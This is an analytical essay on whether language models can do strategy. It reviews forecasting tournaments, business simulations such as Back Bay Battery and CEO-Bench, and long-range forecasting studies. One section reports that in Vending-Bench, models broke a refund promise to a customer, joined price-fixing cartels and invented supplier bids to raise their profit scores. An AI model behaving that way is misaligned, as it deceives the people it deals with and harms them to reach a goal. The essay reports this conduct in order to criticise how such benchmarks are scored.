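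An investor who can fund five projects should care more about the money measure. Officials choosing an energy policy may care most about avoiding the worst options, but neither measure gives special weight to the bottom of the ranking. An adviser's record of ranking options well overall may not show that it can identify the one that would ruin the budget.

### A simple rule that did nearly as well

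The researchers compared the models with people and with chance, but the funding totals they published also allow a comparison with a simple rule. By Kickstarter's categories, 13 of the 30 projects were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. The eight projects that raised the most were all physical. A rule that ranked every physical product above all the software, and treated projects within each group as tied, would have had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with the results, well above the best investor's and also above the average model's.

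This rule was chosen after seeing the results, but it would also have scored about 0.58 on the second set of projects. Much of the models' advantage over people may therefore have come from knowing what Kickstarter's customers buy. The models were prompted to act as expert crowdfunding analysts, while the managers got no such instruction, although the summaries did mention crowdfunding.

The best models did more than apply this rule. Choosing five of the 13 physical products at random would capture about 42% of the top-five money on average, while several models captured more than 83%. But a two-category rule that scores 0.63 considerably weakens the researchers' argument that the models' success is hard to explain as surface-level pattern matching. A pattern that holds for gadgets and apps would also not help a model with questions about reactors.

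### Which benchmarks predicted success

The researchers then checked whether the models' scores on three well-known benchmarks predicted how well they did in the tournament. The officials face a similar problem.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written for experts, accounted for 32% of the variance in tournament scores across the 19 models (r = 0.57). LiveCodeBench, the programming test, accounted for 9% (r = 0.30), and MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, for 4% (r = 0.20). Only the first relationship was statistically significant.

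The researchers suggest that foresight depends on combining ideas from different fields, which Humanity's Last Exam requires, rather than on recalling facts or following procedures. A simpler explanation is that MMLU-Pro had become so easy that it no longer separated the better models. Twelve of the 19 models scored between 83% and 88% on it, but their scores on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from about 11% to 27%.

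Scores on the three benchmarks are also strongly correlated with each other across these models, at between 0.73 and 0.89. When the researchers put all three into one regression, the estimated effect of Humanity's Last Exam nearly doubled and the effects of the other two became negative. A regression on 19 models can't reliably separate the effects of such similar predictors. The negative estimates aren't good evidence that programming skill harms foresight, because their margins of error were larger than the estimates.

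Three of the 19 entries were GPT-5 at different reasoning settings, so the effective sample is even smaller than 19. Even if all 19 were independent, the true correlation with Humanity's Last Exam could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.81.

Generally stronger models did not always have better foresight. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest MMLU-Pro score of the group, yet both Claude models finished near the bottom among the models in the tournament. The smallest of Google's three Gemma models beat the largest.

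### Correcting for a noisy measure

The tournament measured the models' ability imprecisely, so even a perfect benchmark would not have predicted its results perfectly. Each model's score depended partly on its skill at ranking such projects and partly on luck with these 30. The order in which the models finished correlated at only 0.54 between this set and the second set of projects, which gives a rough idea of how much was luck.

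If luck in one set is unrelated to luck in the other, and both measure the same skill equally well, then skill accounts for 54% of the variance in the scores. The correlation between a model's score and its actual skill is the square root of this, or about 0.73. A benchmark that measured the skill perfectly would therefore show a correlation of only 0.73 with the tournament. Dividing by this ceiling corrects the observed correlation:

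corrected correlation = observed correlation / √0.54

| Benchmark | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The corrected figure for Humanity's Last Exam is close to the median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between pairs of ordinary benchmarks. On this reading, predicting which ventures raise money depends on general capability about as much as a typical benchmark does, which supports the view that competence is general.

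But these figures only illustrate how much noise can weaken a correlation, because the figure of 0.54 is very uncertain. With 19 models, the true value could be as high as 0.80, which would reduce the corrected correlation from 0.77 to 0.64. If it were below about 0.32, the corrected correlation would exceed 1, which is impossible. The second set was also harder to rank than the first, because a larger share of its ventures raised almost nothing.

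A larger tournament would be much better than a correction. If 0.54 is about right, skill would account for 90% of the variance in a tournament with just over 200 projects.

### The objection from theory-building

Some strategy scholars think no tournament of this kind could show whether AI is good at strategy. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI predicts from past data, while strategists form theories about cause and effect and then act to create something not yet in the data. They accept that AI beats people at chess and at board games involving negotiation and deception, but deny that this makes the human mind and a language model two versions of the same information-processing machine. A child hears roughly 36.5 million words in its first five years, while a language model of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion words or parts of words.

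Their central concept is the "data-belief asymmetry", in which a belief goes beyond the available evidence or even against it. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Before 1903 the evidence consisted largely of failed attempts, and a forecaster who relied on it would have given the Wright brothers little chance. The brothers used a theory of what a successful aircraft would need to choose their experiments, and those experiments produced the missing evidence.

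An adviser without this ability might rank familiar energy policies very well and still never propose a new one better than all of them. It might also rank such a proposal last if someone else made it, because similar ideas had failed before.

In a later essay, which *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarizes, Felin adds that AI learns what usually happens to ventures of a certain type, but a strategist needs to know what could make a particular venture an exception. McBride (2026) offers a related explanation in *Mean Articulation Machines*. Language models learn to predict text, so they favour ideas that appear often in their training data and neglect rare ones. McBride expects them to be good at summarizing and applying standard business frameworks, but thinks strategic and scientific breakthroughs are currently beyond them.

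This argument is weakest where it infers what a model can never produce from how it learns. People also learn from the past, and their new theories combine ideas they already had. Training with checked answers rewards a model for being right, even when the right answer is uncommon. If OpenAI is correct that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, models can already make at least one kind of scientific breakthrough, though a proof is far easier to check than a new theory of how to run an energy system.

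### Does the tournament answer the objection?

The researchers say the tournament supports AI's advantage in one part of strategy, evaluating options that someone else has supplied. They concede that it may not have required theory-building. The summaries were standardized, and the results came within weeks and depended on many individual customers rather than on a few rivals planning their responses. The forecasters also didn't have to carry out the projects they chose. The researchers compare their setting to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is convenient.

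The simple rule about physical products strengthens this concession. Felin and McBride would both expect AI to be good at spotting what usually sells, so the models' success is weak evidence against either of them.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* sets out four levels of strategic reasoning that help to show how far the tournament was from the officials' decision:

1. Forecasting what will happen if present patterns continue, such as the demand for electricity.
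2. Estimating the effect of a familiar action, such as adding another reactor of an existing design.
3. Judging an action that is new to the decision-maker, such as adopting another country's way of financing reactors.
4. Working out a new causal model that would make a desired future possible, such as an energy system unlike any that exists.

The tournament tested the first level. Choosing a 20-year programme requires at least the second and third, and finding the best programme may require the fourth. An AI adviser that is strong only at evaluation could still be very useful if someone else has already proposed the right option, provided its skill extends to interventions and unfamiliar conditions, which the tournament did not test.

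The essay also argues that organizations will hand decisions to AI where they can measure its performance, even if it does not reason as people do. Its example is algorithmic trading, where traders could quickly see whether the machines made money. It lists four conditions for such trust: frequent feedback, mistakes that people can contain or reverse, a clear definition of success, and someone who is accountable. A nuclear programme clearly fails the first two, and people may disagree about the third.

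Felipe Csaszar, one of the three researchers who ran the tournament, contributed to the same special issue. He thinks the decisive question is whether people can make strategy verifiable enough for AI to learn which present actions lead to better results later. The tournament's working paper suggests building simulated markets where a model could make a decision, see how competitors respond and try again, as robots practise in simulation before moving in the real world.

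## Running a company in a simulation: newer models fell behind

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models run a battery company for eight years in a simulation. Business schools use the exercise to teach strategy, and hundreds of students have taken it. Unlike in the Kickstarter tournament, each decision affects the next, and some results take years to arrive. Scores rose from the earliest models to those of early 2025, but several of the most capable later models did worse. If general ability carried over to strategy, they should have done better.

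### The battery company

The exercise is called Back Bay Battery. The company sells an established type of battery, which brings in about 80% of its initial revenue, and supercapacitors, an emerging technology that brings in the rest. Each year the player chooses 14 numbers: a price and a sales forecast for each product, and the division of a research budget among five properties of each, such as energy density and recharge time.

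Suppose the first year's forecasts imply revenue of $160 million (the dollar figures here are invented). The rules cap research spending at 3% of forecast revenue, or $4.8 million. The player spends $3 million on making the old battery cheaper to produce and $1.8 million on the supercapacitor's energy density. At the end of the year, the $1.8 million has reduced profit and produced no new sales. A single year of funding almost never pays off, so the player has to decide, without knowing if the research is working, whether to keep funding it.

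Around the fourth year, foreign competitors push down the price of the old battery. A player who has cut production costs can lower the price and keep some of the market. If the supercapacitor has had several years of focused funding, it may soon be good enough for customers to want, and its sales can then grow very quickly. A player who spent the whole $4.8 million on the old battery every year may have made more profit until then, but has no product to replace the battery.

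Spending heavily on supercapacitors from the start usually fails too, because the old battery's profits pay for the research. Inflated sales forecasts raise the research budget, but a player whose sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year is fired. Three consecutive years of losses also end the game. Officials face a similar choice when they divide money between existing power stations and reactors that will produce nothing for a decade.

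### How Allen and McDonald tested the models

The researchers tested 21 proprietary models and 13 open ones, which anyone can download. In each simulated year, a program gave the model the information a student would see and entered the model's decisions.

Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, and four already knew the exercise well enough to describe it in detail. The program therefore disguised the names, calling the company "EnergyCo" and the supercapacitor a "Quantum Storage Cell". When asked about the exercise under its new name, none of the six could give useful advice. A model could still have recognized the situation from its structure, but this result makes a memorized solution less likely.

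The main score averages cumulative profit, cumulative revenue and the final year's revenue from supercapacitors, each scaled so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1.

Allen and McDonald compared the models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American university between 2018 and 2025. The students' cumulative profit averaged $62.1 million, and the margin of error implies a standard deviation of about $80 million. If their profits followed a bell curve, about 22% would have lost money over the whole game, so the average student is not a very demanding standard. But the students were taking a course on how new technologies displace old ones, so they probably knew what to expect.

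### Which models did well

GPT-3.5 and the other early models scored well below the students. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the student average. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the students and only slightly above GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which Allen and McDonald added in December 2025, also scored below the students. Open models mostly scored much lower than proprietary ones, but the newest open models showed no clear decline.

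GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made relatively high profits but had low total revenue and very little revenue from supercapacitors. GPT-5's stated reasons for pausing the research were its long lead times and poor fit with current demand, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated aim was to save its limited capital for the core business. These models also tended to be fired earlier in the simulation, which partly explains their low total revenue. But their revenue was low relative to their profit even in the years before they were fired.

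The decline doesn't follow release dates exactly. The versions of o3 and o4-mini in the study date from 16 April 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4 is a month newer. The weaker results came mainly from companies' most capable models, and several of the best came from lighter ones. All of these models are now several generations old.

### Science scores and strategy scores

Allen and McDonald compared models' results in the simulation with their scores on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science. From GPT-3.5 to o4-mini, models with higher science scores generally ran the company better, but from o3-mini to GPT-5, they generally ran it worse. Simulation results were also compared with scores on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two chat replies without knowing which models wrote them. That relationship flattened or reversed among the latest models. The study charts these patterns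 but gives no correlation coefficients, so their strength is hard to judge.

The reversal on GPQA also looks sharper because of where Allen and McDonald divided the models. Their two ranges overlap, and both include o3-mini and o4-mini, the two highest scorers. Even if the scores are random, a trend will usually slope up when it ends at the highest scores and down when it starts there. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 are better evidence of a real decline, because Allen and McDonald ran those models four months after most of the others.

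If the decline is real, it would be a case of inverse scaling, in which more capable models do worse on a task. Officials who chose among the leading models by their science scores would then tend to pick the worse managers. Choosing by a record of predicting business outcomes would not have helped them either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in the first Kickstarter tournament.

### What the models were trying to achieve

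The models had to make strategic decisions based on the information provided, but the prompt didn't specify whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth in the new technology. The exercise leaves this open for students too. A model aiming for profit over eight years would have had good reason to neglect supercapacitors, and GPT-5's profits were relatively high.

The ranking therefore depends on the weights. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for supercapacitors, and another scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 (invented scores). With equal weights, the second model wins by 0.57 to 0.43. If profit counts for 60% and the other measures for 20% each, the first wins by 0.62 to 0.58. Allen and McDonald acknowledge that their score is sensitive to the weights and advise reading it alongside the separate measures.

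Weighting the three measures equally also makes growth count for most of the score, because two of them largely reward the same thing. Among the models, total revenue and final supercapacitor revenue correlated at 0.76, while profit correlated at only 0.51 with total revenue and 0.20 with final supercapacitor revenue.

To check whether the models had misunderstood the goal, Allen and McDonald ran them again with an instruction to maximize revenue from the new technology while keeping existing markets profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but still did worse than the lighter models had done with the original prompt. This suggests that misunderstanding the goal was not their only problem. But the score still counted profit and total revenue, which the models had not been told to maximize. A cleaner test would include the exact scoring rules in the prompt.

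Adding the same instruction made o3-mini much worse. It and similar models spent too much on supercapacitors, lost money and were soon out of a job. Average scores fell, and newer models now tended to do better than older ones, so the pattern that makes the study surprising disappeared.

The ranking also changed when the firing rule was removed. GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the study, came first, and o3-mini did noticeably worse. Allen and McDonald explain that o3-mini had often done well because its cautious prices kept it from being fired, not because it invested boldly in the new technology. In many runs it spent very little on supercapacitors and still ended with about $50 million of revenue from them. o3-mini's first place in the main test is therefore weak evidence of foresight. Most other models kept roughly their old positions, and GPT-5 and o3 again made high profits with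 little supercapacitor revenue. These checks changed the prompt and the firing rule but not the models' reasoning settings, which might also affect the ranking.

### One simulated future

Back Bay Battery is deterministic, so the same decisions produce the same results. Its designers built it to teach that companies decline if they ignore a disruptive technology, and the supercapacitor can succeed in every game. Real companies have to choose among new technologies, most of which fail. If a $10 million research programme has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $40 million, its expected return is $8 million, and a company should turn it down, even though that decision will look shortsighted if the technology works.

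GPT-5's caution might therefore be a good general policy that does badly in this simulation. Running the same game hundreds of times can't settle this, because the future is the same each time. But the game contains signs that the old battery will become obsolete, and a good strategist should have noticed them. Allen and McDonald suggest that training models for coding, chat and science may have made them worse at handling uncertainty, but showing this would require many simulations, including some where the new technology fails.

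GPT-4o's results varied a lot between simulations. It beat the average student at Back Bay Battery. *AI as boss*, from heise online, describes an earlier experiment, in 2024, with a different company simulation. GPT-4o outperformed human players there on almost every measure, but the virtual board fired it sooner than any of the students because it adapted badly to a sudden market slump.

### Newer models in other simulations

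Several groups published longer and more complicated business simulations in 2026, and the newest models usually do best. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave models $1 million to start a software company and run it for 500 simulated days. The model can't observe what customers want or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales, cancellations and social media posts. The score is the cash left at the end, and the company goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. Each of the 16 models had three attempts.

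Only three models finished even their best attempt with more than they started with. Those three were among the newest, and they did far better than earlier models from the same companies. Claude Opus 4.7 ended its best run with about $71,000, compared with $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5. But these figures are unstable. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported the first version of the results, which Chen and colleagues later replaced:

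| Player | Best run, first version | Best run, revised version | Bankruptcies, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Simple rule, no AI | $15.76 million | $15.76 million | – |

In the first version, three models beat a simple rule that keeps prices fixed and concentrates on a few groups of customers, but in the revised version none does. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings of the rule and reported the best one.

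Ranking models by their best run also rewards risky strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, for an average of about $3.8 million. An investor with shares in many companies might accept those odds, but a government can't spread its risk that way because it has only one energy policy.

The goal affects behaviour here too. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers midway through its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. Since only cash on day 500 counts, running down the business can be sensible. Back Bay Battery penalizes similar behaviour by counting the new technology's revenue in the final year. A model with the same strategic skill in both simulations could therefore rank high in one and low in the other.

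CEO-Bench also includes a small, direct test of whether models that forecast well over the short term get better long-run results. Every week, the models had to predict their cash balance four weeks ahead. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that later went bankrupt in every run. This supports the officials' inference from forecasts to strategy, but Chen and colleagues chose the five models from the top and bottom of the ranking, which exaggerates the relationship. They also measured errors as percentages of actual cash, so the same dollar mistake counted as a larger error for a model that was running out of money.

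As in ARC-AGI-3, the software around the model made a large difference. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted less often and did worse in their developers' own coding tools than in the researchers' minimal harness.

Recent, capable models also led in two other simulations. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), models ran a startup for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, turning $200,000 into an average of $1.27 million. GLM-5 made almost as much, $1.21 million, at about an eleventh of the computing cost. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had six AI agents trade with each other as farmers, roasters and retailers for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra.

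*EnterpriseArena*, a simulation of managing a company's finances for 132 months, fits this pattern less well. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) reports that only 16% of runs across eleven models lasted to the end, and that larger models were not reliably better. Simple rules don't always beat models either. In *FM-Bench* (2026), which put models in charge of a football club for 20 simulated years, every model lasted the full period, while scripted players that followed fixed rules failed in seven of their nine runs.

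Together, these results make a general decline in strategic ability among newer models unlikely. They don't show that the Back Bay Battery findings were wrong for the models tested, because most of the later simulations used newer models and gave them clearer goals.

### When a better score means worse conduct

In Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and tries to make as much money as possible. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, and the score is the final balance averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017, Gemini 3 $5,478 and GPT-5.2 $3,591. Claude saved money by promising a customer a refund and then not paying it. In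 a version with several competing machines, it also fixed the price of bottled water with a rival.

Claude Opus 4.8 then did worse than its predecessors, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls it a step forward in alignment, meaning that it behaved more as people would want. It still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models, and Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in those models. The lower score may partly reflect a refusal to cheat, which would make it a poor measure of strategic skill. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record with an average balance of $11,182 and had invented bids from suppliers in the process.

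A score like this combines how well the adviser can pursue a goal with what it will do to reach it, and officials need to know these separately. An adviser told to minimize the price of electricity might propose an excellent plan for doing so and leave out the accident risk.

### Rivals and known rules

Most of these simulations use fixed formulas for competitors, but the results of a treaty or an energy policy depend on how other governments respond. *CEO Arena* (2026) puts eight AI-run companies in the same market for 500 simulated days. To measure one agent's effect, it replaces that agent with a standard policy, keeps the other agents and the economic conditions the same, and compares the outcomes. Most agents lost money on average, and some that gained did so while the market as a whole lost. An AI arms-control adviser could similarly recommend a step that briefly helps one country but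 leaves both worse off.

Simulations also have a limit that adding rivals doesn't remove. *Business Arena* (2026) notes that simpler environments are easier to score but leave out much of what makes business hard. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), the Kickstarter tournament paper, goes further, objecting that simulations test performance against known payoffs rather than foresight about uncertain outcomes. The player doesn't know the payoffs, but the designers had to decide them in advance, including whether supercapacitors would succeed. A model can be excellent at discovering rules the designers wrote and still misjudge what reactors will be worth in 2046.

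## Long-range forecasts in which stronger models did worse

Researchers can also use a simulation to score long-range forecasts the same day, by running the simulated world forward. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 28 models this way in *Is Capability a Liability?*. Models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the single measure of general capability, forecast better at short range and worse at long range. The researchers found a similar pattern in real data, including measles and house prices. If this pattern holds for energy, officials who chose the most capable model as an adviser might get a worse forecast of the 2040s.

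However, the stronger models did better at every range on yes/no questions about the same simulated worlds, so the models' ranking depends on how the researchers score the forecasts.

### Forecasting a range of values

Planners often need an amount, not just the probability of an event. Suppose electricity demand from data centres is growing by 15% a year. Demand would be about 16 times as high if that growth lasted 20 years, but would only double if it stopped after five. A useful forecast for 2046 has to cover both possibilities.

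The models gave such forecasts as five quantiles, which are the values they thought the outcome had a 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% chance of falling below. Pinball loss scores each quantile separately. For a 90th percentile of *q* and an outcome of *y*, it is

0.9 × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome is above *q*, and 0.1 × (*q* − *y*) if it is below

For the 10th percentile, the weights are the other way round. Suppose forecaster A puts the 90th percentile at 200 and forecaster B puts it at 1,000:

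| Outcome | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 0 |

If these are the only possible outcomes, B loses 80 more than A when the outcome is low and 720 less when it is high. B's forecast is better on average only if the high outcome has more than a 10% chance. The threshold is 10% because the outcome should exceed a 90th percentile forecast 10% of the time.

The weights can also reflect practical costs. If each megawatt of shortage costs a country nine times as much as each megawatt of surplus, it should build enough capacity to meet the 90th percentile of demand. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) similarly scores forecasts at the 95th percentile because the aim is to prepare for high numbers of arrivals.

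The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines the pinball losses for all quantiles into one number. Researchers who have only five quantiles fill in the rest by drawing straight lines between them. CRPS also equals the sum of the Brier scores for the yes/no questions of whether the outcome will exceed each possible threshold. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better.

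### Forecasts in simulated worlds

The simulated worlds in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) come from Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations, here all controlled by computer players, found cities, develop technologies, trade and fight. The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and give the model a report of about 300 lines on the game's history, including how much money each civilization had at five-turn intervals. The model then forecasts six quantities, such as money, territory and number of cities, at seven points from 30 to 210 turns ahead.

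The games are newly generated, so no model could have seen the results in training. Nine models that the researchers checked answered questions about the current turn almost perfectly, so reading the report was not the problem.

These are the rank correlations between ECI and accuracy, where a positive number means that stronger models did better:

| Type of question | 30 turns ahead | 210 turns ahead |
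|---|---|---|
| Amounts, scored by CRPS (28 models) | +0.67 | −0.42 |
| Yes/no, scored by Brier score (31 models) | +0.63 | +0.56 |

Merrill and colleagues give +0.45 for the yes/no questions, which covers all horizons together and a slightly different set of models.

The −0.42 correlation has a margin of error from −0.72 to −0.02, which barely excludes zero. Many of the models are closely related, which could make the evidence look stronger than it is, but the correlation was −0.68 when the researchers kept only the strongest model from each of 16 release lineages. A more serious concern is that the roughly 330 questions at each horizon seem to come from only 11 games. The margin of error accounts for the choice of models but not of games, and one unexpected war could affect every model's score. Repeating the test on a new set of games would be a better check.

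The result also depends heavily on money. The correlation at 210 turns was −0.46 for money and −0.36 for territory, but only about −0.1 for population and number of cities. It was positive for the number of technologies (+0.22), which can't fall, and for the overall score (+0.12). Money is the most volatile of the six, falling by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of cases. When Merrill and colleagues left money out, the correlation for the other three quantities that can fall was −0.26, which could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

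It is also unclear whether people would do better. In a small pilot, ten people forecast 24 of the quantities, and their average forecast was no more accurate than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

### Why the scoring rule changes the ranking

The yes/no questions differed from the questions about amounts, so the format might have caused the difference in results. To test this, Merrill and colleagues used the five-quantile forecasts to calculate the probability each model's forecast implied that the outcome would exceed a threshold, set at the median outcome. For the four quantities that can fall, the correlation with ECI was +0.50 by Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS. The forecasts were identical, so only the scoring rule can explain the difference.

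A yes/no question limits the penalty for a bad forecast. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a civilization will have more than 500 gold, and the civilization ends up with 100. The Brier score is 0.81 whether the model's 90th percentile was 1,000 or 100,000. The pinball loss for that percentile is 90 if it was 1,000 and 9,990 if it was 100,000.

The stronger models lost their advantage mostly at the top of the forecast range. For the four quantities that can fall, the correlation between ECI and accuracy at the 90th percentile dropped from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns, while the correlation at the 10th percentile hardly changed. Stronger models raised the high end of their forecasts to allow for much more growth, but did not raise the low end to match.

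The leading systems probably now match superforecasters on ForecastBench, but the benchmark covers only the probabilities of events. Officials could not tell from a model's results on it whether the model overestimates amounts in this way.

### Growth that stops

Freeciv is too complicated to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics from a standard model of how diseases spread. The number of new infections each day is

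infection rate × susceptible people × infected people / population

In a population of 100,000 with 90,000 susceptible people, 1,000 infected people and a daily infection rate of 0.3, 270 more people become infected in a day. If 15% of the 1,000 recover that day, the number infected grows by 120, or 12%. Growth slows as fewer susceptible people remain, and sometime between day 70 and day 149 a public-health measure also cuts the infection rate by 30 to 70%.

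The models received the first 60 days as a list of numbers, with no indication that these were infections, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Extending 12% daily growth for 210 days would multiply the number of infections by about 20 billion. Stronger models detected the growth better and extended it further. The correlation between ECI and accuracy was −0.62.

For comparison, the researchers generated series that grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way. Stronger models did better on these, with a correlation of +0.61. (An appendix gives +0.52, and the result is described as null elsewhere, but neither shows a reversal.) Stronger models also did better when the drop was permanent (+0.70). A sudden drop therefore makes stronger models do worse only if the growth before it is fast enough for a mistaken extrapolation to become enormous.

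Merrill and colleagues did not test cases in which rapid growth continues, because they expected them to add nothing. Such a test would show whether the stronger models' high forecasts are accurate when growth lasts. An official deciding how many reactors to build does not know in advance whether demand will keep growing.

### Model size and further training

ECI combines many differences between models, including size, age and training methods. To separate two of them, Merrill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each came as a base model and as a version with post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The models continued each list of numbers ten times, and the ten continuations served as the forecast. These are the median CRPS values 210 steps ahead, across 100 series of each type:

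| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, base | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70B, post-trained | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405B, base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405B, post-trained | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two together made them much worse than either alone. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. At 16 steps ahead, it never increased the error that much for either model. The models did not state quantiles in this experiment, so the five-quantile format can't fully explain the earlier results.

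Post-training may work differently in other model families. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the probability that a project would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. Post-training raised the sum of the two in all four pairs of Llama models and lowered it in all five pairs of Qwen models. They interpret a high sum as optimism, which is questionable because overestimating the chance of failure raises the sum just as much. Still, the results show that post-training can push probability judgments in opposite directions.

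### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues then tried real data, again as unlabelled numbers. The measles data are the most convincing because they cover every American state and season from 1928 to 1962 with enough data and a peak of at least 50 cases, 1,339 in all, rather than seasons picked for a dramatic rise and fall. The models saw 12 weeks of rising case counts. The correlation between ECI and accuracy was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead, reached zero at about eight weeks and was −0.41 at 20 weeks.

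The results for the other series were similar, except for influenza:

| Data | Cases | Longest horizon | Correlation, unlabelled | Change after naming the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial epidemics | 50 | 210 days | −0.62 | +0.24 |
| Measles | 1,339 state-seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 | +0.36 |
| COVID-19 | 60 countries | 210 days | −0.54 | +0.88 |
| House prices | 19 American cities | 36 months | −0.67 | +0.86 |
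| Hyperinflation | 12 episodes | 48 months | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| Influenza (recent) | 50 regional seasons | – | +0.14 | – |

The changes in the last column come from slightly different sets of models, so adding them to the correlations gives only approximate results.

Merrill and colleagues think influenza showed no reversal because its outbreaks grow less explosively. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With 27 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.5, which overlaps with the range for measles. Only seven models produced usable forecasts for a second set of influenza data, from 1919 to 1951.

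The measles result is also less secure than the number of cases suggests, because it compares only 28 models. When Merrill and colleagues removed the three Mistral models, which were fairly weak by ECI but among the best at this task, the correlation at 16 weeks weakened from −0.40 to −0.20 (p = 0.34).

### Telling the model what the numbers mean

Officials asking about electricity demand would name the subject rather than supply unlabelled numbers, so the results with named subjects are closer to real use. These results are mixed. Stronger models forecast COVID-19 better once they knew the country and starting date, and they no longer did worse on house prices. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference.

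The improvements for COVID-19 and house prices may come from memorized outcomes. If a model can identify the task as forecasting American house prices from the end of 2005, it can use descriptions of the crash that followed from its training data. Training data can't include outcomes from 2046, so it can't help with forecasts for that year in the same way.

A stricter test with measles avoids most of this problem. Merrill and colleagues told the models, in one added sentence, that the numbers tracked a communicable disease in a population, but didn't name the disease, place or year. This information helped more at 20 weeks, where the correlation among 23 models went from −0.50 to −0.08, than at 12 weeks, where it went from −0.49 to −0.39.

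The hyperinflation result is harder to explain, because four of the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly what had been happening in each country. While forecasting prices in Brazil after 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high. Similarly, some of the small networks that Tsiokos trained had learned the right information but did not use it in their predictions.

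A general warning that the trend might not continue improved forecasts of house prices but not of COVID-19 or hyperinflation. The Freeciv models had a full description of the game world, and the stronger ones still did worse at long range, so officials can't assume that giving a model context will solve the problem.

### Better calibrated but more costly

The stronger models were better than the weaker ones at one important thing, setting 90th percentiles. If a model's 90th percentiles are right, 90% of outcomes should fall below them. For the Freeciv quantities that can decrease, only 61% of outcomes did at 210 turns, averaged across models. For measles at 16 weeks, only 21% did. The stronger models came closer to 90% in both cases (correlations of +0.53 and +0.54).

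The most common mistake with measles was to forecast too few cases, and stronger models made it less often. They still scored worse because their overestimates, though less common, could be extremely large. Mistral's models had an average CRPS of about 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 averaged more than 100,000. Merrill and colleagues say stronger models did worse in the many routine seasons when cases stayed low. But if about four-fifths of outcomes were above the typical model's 90th percentile, a minority of extreme forecasts probably accounts for most of the difference in scores.

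The yes/no scores for measles also support this. The researchers set nine thresholds, from a level that 10% of outcomes fell below to one that 90% fell below, and the stronger models did better at all nine. CRPS adds up the results for every possible threshold, so the stronger models' worse CRPS must come mostly from thresholds higher than almost all the actual outcomes.

Officials would easily notice a forecast of more measles cases than people. An upper limit based on population would remove the worst of these errors, although a model given only unlabelled numbers can't apply one. A forecast of electricity demand that is three times too high is more dangerous, because it may look reasonable and lead to billions in unnecessary spending.

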